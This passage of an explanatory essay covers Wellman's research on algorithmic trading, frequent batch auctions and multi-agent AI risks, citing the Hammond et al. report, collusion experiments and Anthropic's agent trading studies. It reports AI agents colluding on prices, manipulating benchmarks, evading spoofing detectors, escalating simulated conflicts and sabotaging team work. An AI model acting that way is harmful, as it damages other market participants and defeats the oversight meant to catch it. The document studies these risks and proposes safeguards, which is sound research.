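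Cooper, Davis and colleagues (2020) make a broader case for light regulation in *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets*. They propose criteria for prudent and ethical trading systems, and argue that a market full of such systems will evolve to be more effective if it is "unfettered by excessive regulation". They think this is largely happening already, and that society should benefit.

Competition can remove bad strategies, and some of Wang and Wellman's simulated traders stopped using the order book once a spoofer appeared. But others kept using it, and the spoofer kept finding victims. Cooper and colleagues also assume that the systems are already prudent and ethical. If spoofing earns more than honest trading, as it did for Byrd's agent, competition may favor spoofers unless somebody enforces a rule against them.

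### Changing the market itself

A different approach is to change how the exchange works so that harmful strategies are no longer profitable. Wellman does not treat all automated trading as a problem. His group studied market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. In a thin market, with few traders, a seller might wait a long time for a buyer, but a market maker can buy from her now and sell later. Wellman told the Senate that algorithmic market makers made markets more efficient and could help investors, particularly when the market was thin and the market makers competed.

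In a thick market, market makers could take gains away from investors. Buyers and sellers there would soon find each other anyway, so a market maker adds little but still takes a margin. A single rule encouraging or discouraging market making everywhere would therefore do harm in some markets.

Wellman is more critical of latency arbitrage, which means profiting from tiny advantages in reaction time. In 2013, he explained the problem to the CFTC in a letter with Barr, Rajan and the doctoral student Elaine Wah. US shares trade on several exchanges. A public feed combines the exchanges' best prices but lags by some milliseconds. Fast traders pay for direct connections to the exchanges and see the prices first.

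Suppose one buyer would pay up to $6 for a share and one seller would accept $4, but their orders reach different exchanges before the public feed has caught up. A fast trader can buy at $4, sell at $6 and keep the $2. Then another buyer arrives who would pay $10, and another seller who wants at least $8. They trade with each other for a gain of $2, bringing the total gain to $4. Without the fast trader, the $10 buyer could have bought from the $4 seller for a gain of $6, so the fast trader has made a profit but reduced the total gain from trade.

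This is an invented example, but Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in a simulation with two exchanges. An infinitely fast arbitrageur reduced the total gains from trade, even counting its own profits. The slight separation between the exchanges had stopped some buyers and sellers from trading too hastily, and the arbitrageur undid that benefit.

Their remedy was the frequent batch auction, which Wellman had been advocating since 2009. The exchange collects orders for a short fixed interval, keeps them secret, then matches them all at once. If all four orders from the example were in one batch, the exchange would match the $10 buyer with the $4 seller and leave the other two unmatched. In the simulation, a single market that cleared every second eliminated the arbitrageur's advantage and raised the total gains, even after a steep discount for the time traders spent waiting.

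Batching also makes speed less valuable. In a continuous market, a trader who is a millisecond faster than her rivals can beat them to every piece of news. With one-second auctions, she can do so only if the news arrives in the last millisecond before the market clears, or about one time in a thousand. This would weaken the incentive to spend billions of dollars on faster connections.

Batching could also make some spoofing harder. Coscia's whole cycle took well under a second, so in a one-second auction he could have placed and cancelled his fake orders without anybody seeing them. Batching would do much less to prevent benchmark manipulation, where the trades are real.

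The main drawback of batch auctions is slower price discovery, the process by which new information reaches prices. In a continuous market, a trade can reveal news to everyone almost immediately, but in a batch auction, they have to wait for the next clearing. Wah and colleagues argue that investors would hardly notice a one-second wait, and that some range of intervals would deter the speed race while keeping prices timely enough. They did not try to analyze all the benefits and drawbacks, and they told the CFTC they didn't know enough to firmly recommend requiring or encouraging batch auctions. They suggested that regulators first remove any legal obstacles and let batch auctions operate alongside continuous markets. Ten years later, Wellman was still recommending batch auctions, now to the Senate and with half a second as his example interval.

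## Do the same dangers arise wherever AI agents interact?

Wellman makes few predictions about advanced AI. In 2023, he told the senators not to believe anyone who claimed to know where the technology would be in ten years, five years "or even next year". He said that ChatGPT had surprised even the experts who best understood how it worked, and that companies probably had thousands of projects under way that outsiders couldn't see.

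Wellman's case for studying trading agents is that people can practice governing the agents they already have, even if they can't foresee advanced AI. In 2016 he hoped this would teach lessons for superintelligence. He told Kumar that "we may not be able to manage this threat with 100% reliability", though he hoped that redesigned markets would end some of the arms races. Whether such lessons apply beyond markets depends on how much of the trouble there comes from agents interacting rather than from features specific to finance.

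*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers dangers that arise from how several AI agents interact, and leaves out any that a single system could pose in much the same way. Wellman is one of its 44 authors, listed among twelve major contributors below the lead author, Lewis Hammond, and six organizers. The report states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim, so its arguments aren't necessarily his. One of its case studies describes two papers that Wellman co-wrote, on benchmark manipulation and on spoofers that evade detectors. That shows the influence of his research, but not that he wrote the passage.

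### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together, as when some drivers keep left and others keep right on the same road. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as drivers do in America, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as they do in India. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The researchers had built the disagreement into the experiment, and they expect such problems to fade as AI systems get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate.

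Conflict, in their broad sense, happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. This is convenient for one diner, but if every assistant does it, the restaurants will look fully booked and then be half empty. The bookings resemble a spoofer's orders because the assistant intends to cancel nearly all of them, but it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

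Language models have also done badly with shared resources. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 models had to share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best model preserved the resource in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that harms others. German gas stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Researchers found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, though the margins alone don't show how.

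### Crashes and contagion

The report also names seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One is information asymmetry, where some agents know things that others don't, as in Wellman's work on manipulation. Selection pressures can favor aggressive or deceptive agents if those agents win more often. Commitment is a risk because the ability to make binding promises also lets an agent make binding threats. Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has, as termites build a mound that no single termite could. The authors say they know of no clear and dangerous example among advanced AI agents. Multi-agent security covers new openings for attack, such as harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent. Finance offers the most lessons about the remaining two factors, destabilizing dynamics and network effects.

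Destabilizing dynamics can start from very simple rules. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one program always asks 1% less than its rival, while the rival always asks 30% more. Each round then multiplies the prices by

0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287,

and a $50 book passes $24 million in 52 rounds. If the rival asked only 1% more, the multiplier would be 0.9999 and prices would slowly fall. Either program would look harmless in a test against a fixed price.

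The best-known financial case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. In a crash like this, falling prices lead programs to sell, and their selling pushes prices down further. Competition makes firms use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them, so most of the damage may be done before anyone understands what is happening.

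Hammond and colleagues accept later research finding that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash is therefore better evidence that programs can amplify a shock than that they can create one.

The report also warns that looking for equilibria, as Wellman's method does, can miss what happens while agents keep adapting to each other. A single program using Q-learning will find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several such programs can cycle without ever settling.

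This complicates efforts to solve the problem by designing better markets, because rules that work well at equilibrium are less useful if the agents don't reach it. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by offering what the item is worth to them. Yet research cited in the report found that automated bidders in such auctions may never settle on bidding that amount.

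Network effects come from the way agents are connected. According to the proposal in Kumar, Wellman's team already planned to study them in its 2016 project by modeling how strange prices in one market could set off panics through the network of debts between financial firms.

Errors can spread in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. At first the model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about an article, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. An average loss of about 6% per rewrite is enough to produce this drop. Newer models would presumably lose less each time, but they might also pass information along much longer chains.

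Another danger is that many agents may depend on the same few models, because only a few companies can afford to build the best ones. Agents that look independent could then make the same mistake at the same time. If millions of AI assistants noticed a better interest rate and moved their users' savings on the same day, they could start a bank run, even though each had given its user good advice.

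### Why aligned agents can still do harm together

Hammond and colleagues define alignment narrowly, as acting according to the values and preferences of the person or organization an agent works for. By that definition, the agent that learned to manipulate a benchmark was well aligned with an owner who wanted profit, even though it made that profit at other people's expense. Aligned agents can also do harm when nobody's interests clash, because small errors add up or because the agents react to each other in ways their owners didn't expect. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each agent is not enough to prevent harm.

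Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, so that an aligned agent must also do good. Such an agent would refuse to manipulate a benchmark. But it might still sell in a falling market or pull over to the wrong side of the road, because it can have good intentions without knowing what the other agents are about to do.

The report's main proposal is to test agents together. Developers mostly test their systems in isolation, although the systems will interact in use. Hammond and colleagues want agents tested with varied partners, including hostile ones, and research on how well simulations match the real world. Rival companies might have to share systems they would rather keep secret, so governments may need to arrange the tests.

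The report also suggests borrowing from financial regulation. Stock markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Other groups of agents could have forced pauses, or could return to earlier strategies when their behavior passes some limit. Another idea is to make collusion harder by changing the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move. The report is confusing on this point because it cites the same study once for raising the tick size and once for reducing it.

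The liability problem described in the report is close to Wellman's "AI loophole". If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. When several agents contribute to the harm, a court must also decide how to divide the blame.

### How easily do algorithms collude?

Newer experiments support the report's warning about collusion but suggest that collusion depends heavily on the circumstances. Goldstein describes simulations, run with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which learning programs act as well-informed speculators. When speculators compete, they trade heavily on what they know, which cuts into each other's profits. A cartel would trade less and earn more. The programs learned to hold back like this without communicating when the market had either little or a lot of random noise, but they competed at levels in between.

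When there was little noise, the programs sustained collusion by punishing anyone who broke ranks. As an invented example, suppose two programs each earn 10 per round by holding back. A program that trades heavily earns 15 once, but its rival then retaliates and both earn 6 in every later round. If a program values each round at γ times the one before, it does better by holding back when

10 / (1 − γ) ≥ 15 + 6γ / (1 − γ),

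which requires γ to be at least 5/9. A program that cares enough about later profits will therefore collude. But it must be able to tell from the price that its rival has broken ranks, which is presumably why this kind of collusion fails as noise increases.

When the market was noisy, the cause was poor learning. The programs tried trading heavily, had some bad luck, and gave up on it too soon. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". Other traders suffer much the same harm in both cases, since trading becomes harder and prices contain less information. But an investigator would find no agreement in the noisy market, or even a threat.

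Goldstein argues that such experiments are a good guide to real markets because programs, unlike people, don't behave differently in a laboratory. But the simulated market also has to resemble a real one. In a well-known earlier experiment, two pricing programs needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude. Other work found that when trained programs met new partners, collusion could fade and take about 40,000 rounds to return. Those 40,000 rounds would take about 110 years at one price change a day, or four weeks at one a minute.

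Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, used Wellman's method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, to study collusion over shorter periods. They first trained a large set of pricing programs. Each player then chose a type of trained program and a rule for how it would adapt to its opponent. Luo and colleagues measured collusion with the index

(r − c) / (m − c),

where r is the sellers' average profit, c is what they would earn by competing, and m is what they would earn by acting as a monopoly. If competition pays 10, monopoly pays 20 and the sellers earn 16, the index is 60%.

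When both sellers had the same costs, each of the three kinds of program tested, including those based on language models, had at least one equilibrium with collusion. A firm might therefore choose a colluding program out of self-interest. But firms wouldn't necessarily end up colluding, because the same game can also have competitive equilibria.

Q-learning programs colluded much less when the sellers' costs differed, and also when games were shorter. Earlier research had found that collusion survived unequal costs, but it had given both sellers the same algorithm with the same settings. Since real competitors rarely have identical costs, experiments with identical sellers probably exaggerate the danger. Neighboring gas stations may be among the sellers most likely to collude, because they sell nearly the same product and buy it at similar prices.

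Language models may be harder to deter from colluding. In the same study, those that had colluded more in earlier games tended to collude again, even after an opponent had taken advantage of them.

### Agents that bargain and work for people

Agents did better in a friendlier market. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude, the company's AI model, about what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then haggled with the others on an open trading floor. The experiment was a more controlled sequel to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings through a Slack channel.

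The participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its person. After a five-minute chat, an agent put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as its person, or about 27 of the 45 pairs. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

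A single agent choosing a book for somebody would have the same difficulty, so Project Swap is weak evidence that interaction is the main danger. But it was an easy test, with colleagues exchanging books they didn't want to keep. It does support one of the report's ethical worries, that people with stronger agents will gain an advantage over people with weaker ones. When Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. So someone with a weak agent may not be able to make up for it with better instructions.

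Anthropic found more trouble in other experiments with groups of Claude agents. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as lasting colleagues with their own goals. This may help explain why the book market went well, since an offer to trade is a clear request that the other agent only has to accept, refuse or counter.

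When agents work as a team, each might assume that another has already checked for a problem, so none of them checks. Testing one agent alone could not reveal this, which is another reason to test agents together.

Some conflicts between agents might disappear if one agent served everybody, which Hammond and colleagues see as a partial solution in some cases. It would be a terrible solution in many markets, because a single agent that set prices for competing sellers, such as all the gas stations in a town, would act as a cartel.

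### Without prices, exchanges or regulators

Manipulation is the danger that carries over most easily from finance. A spoofer needs other agents to draw conclusions from what it does, and it needs to gain from their mistakes. Both can happen outside a stock exchange, so an agent could exploit online reviews or restaurant bookings in much the same way if other agents relied on them.

Wellman's way of studying such behavior is harder to apply outside markets. His simulations need a payoff for every combination of strategies, and in a market that payoff is profit or loss. Scoring a team of agents that finishes a report on time but ignores a safety problem is much less straightforward. Researchers can choose a score, but the equilibria then depend on that choice.

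Remedies from finance also rely on institutions that other fields may lack. An exchange can halt trading because the orders pass through it. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models controlled eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even from a neutral start. In such a conflict, a circuit breaker would help only if the rival governments had agreed to obey it.

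One response is to build markets for agents where none exist. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider auctions as a way to allocate resources and resolve competing preferences. They expect that an economy of AI agents will otherwise develop unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy, so its failures could spread. Auctions would provide prices and adjustable rules, but they would also favor whoever had the most to spend, unless the designers prevented it.

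Somebody would still have to enforce the rules. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather divide power among different institutions, as markets do. A trader who suspects spoofing can complain to the exchange or to a regulator, but a person who loses out in a deal between agents on two platforms may find that neither platform has the authority to fix it.
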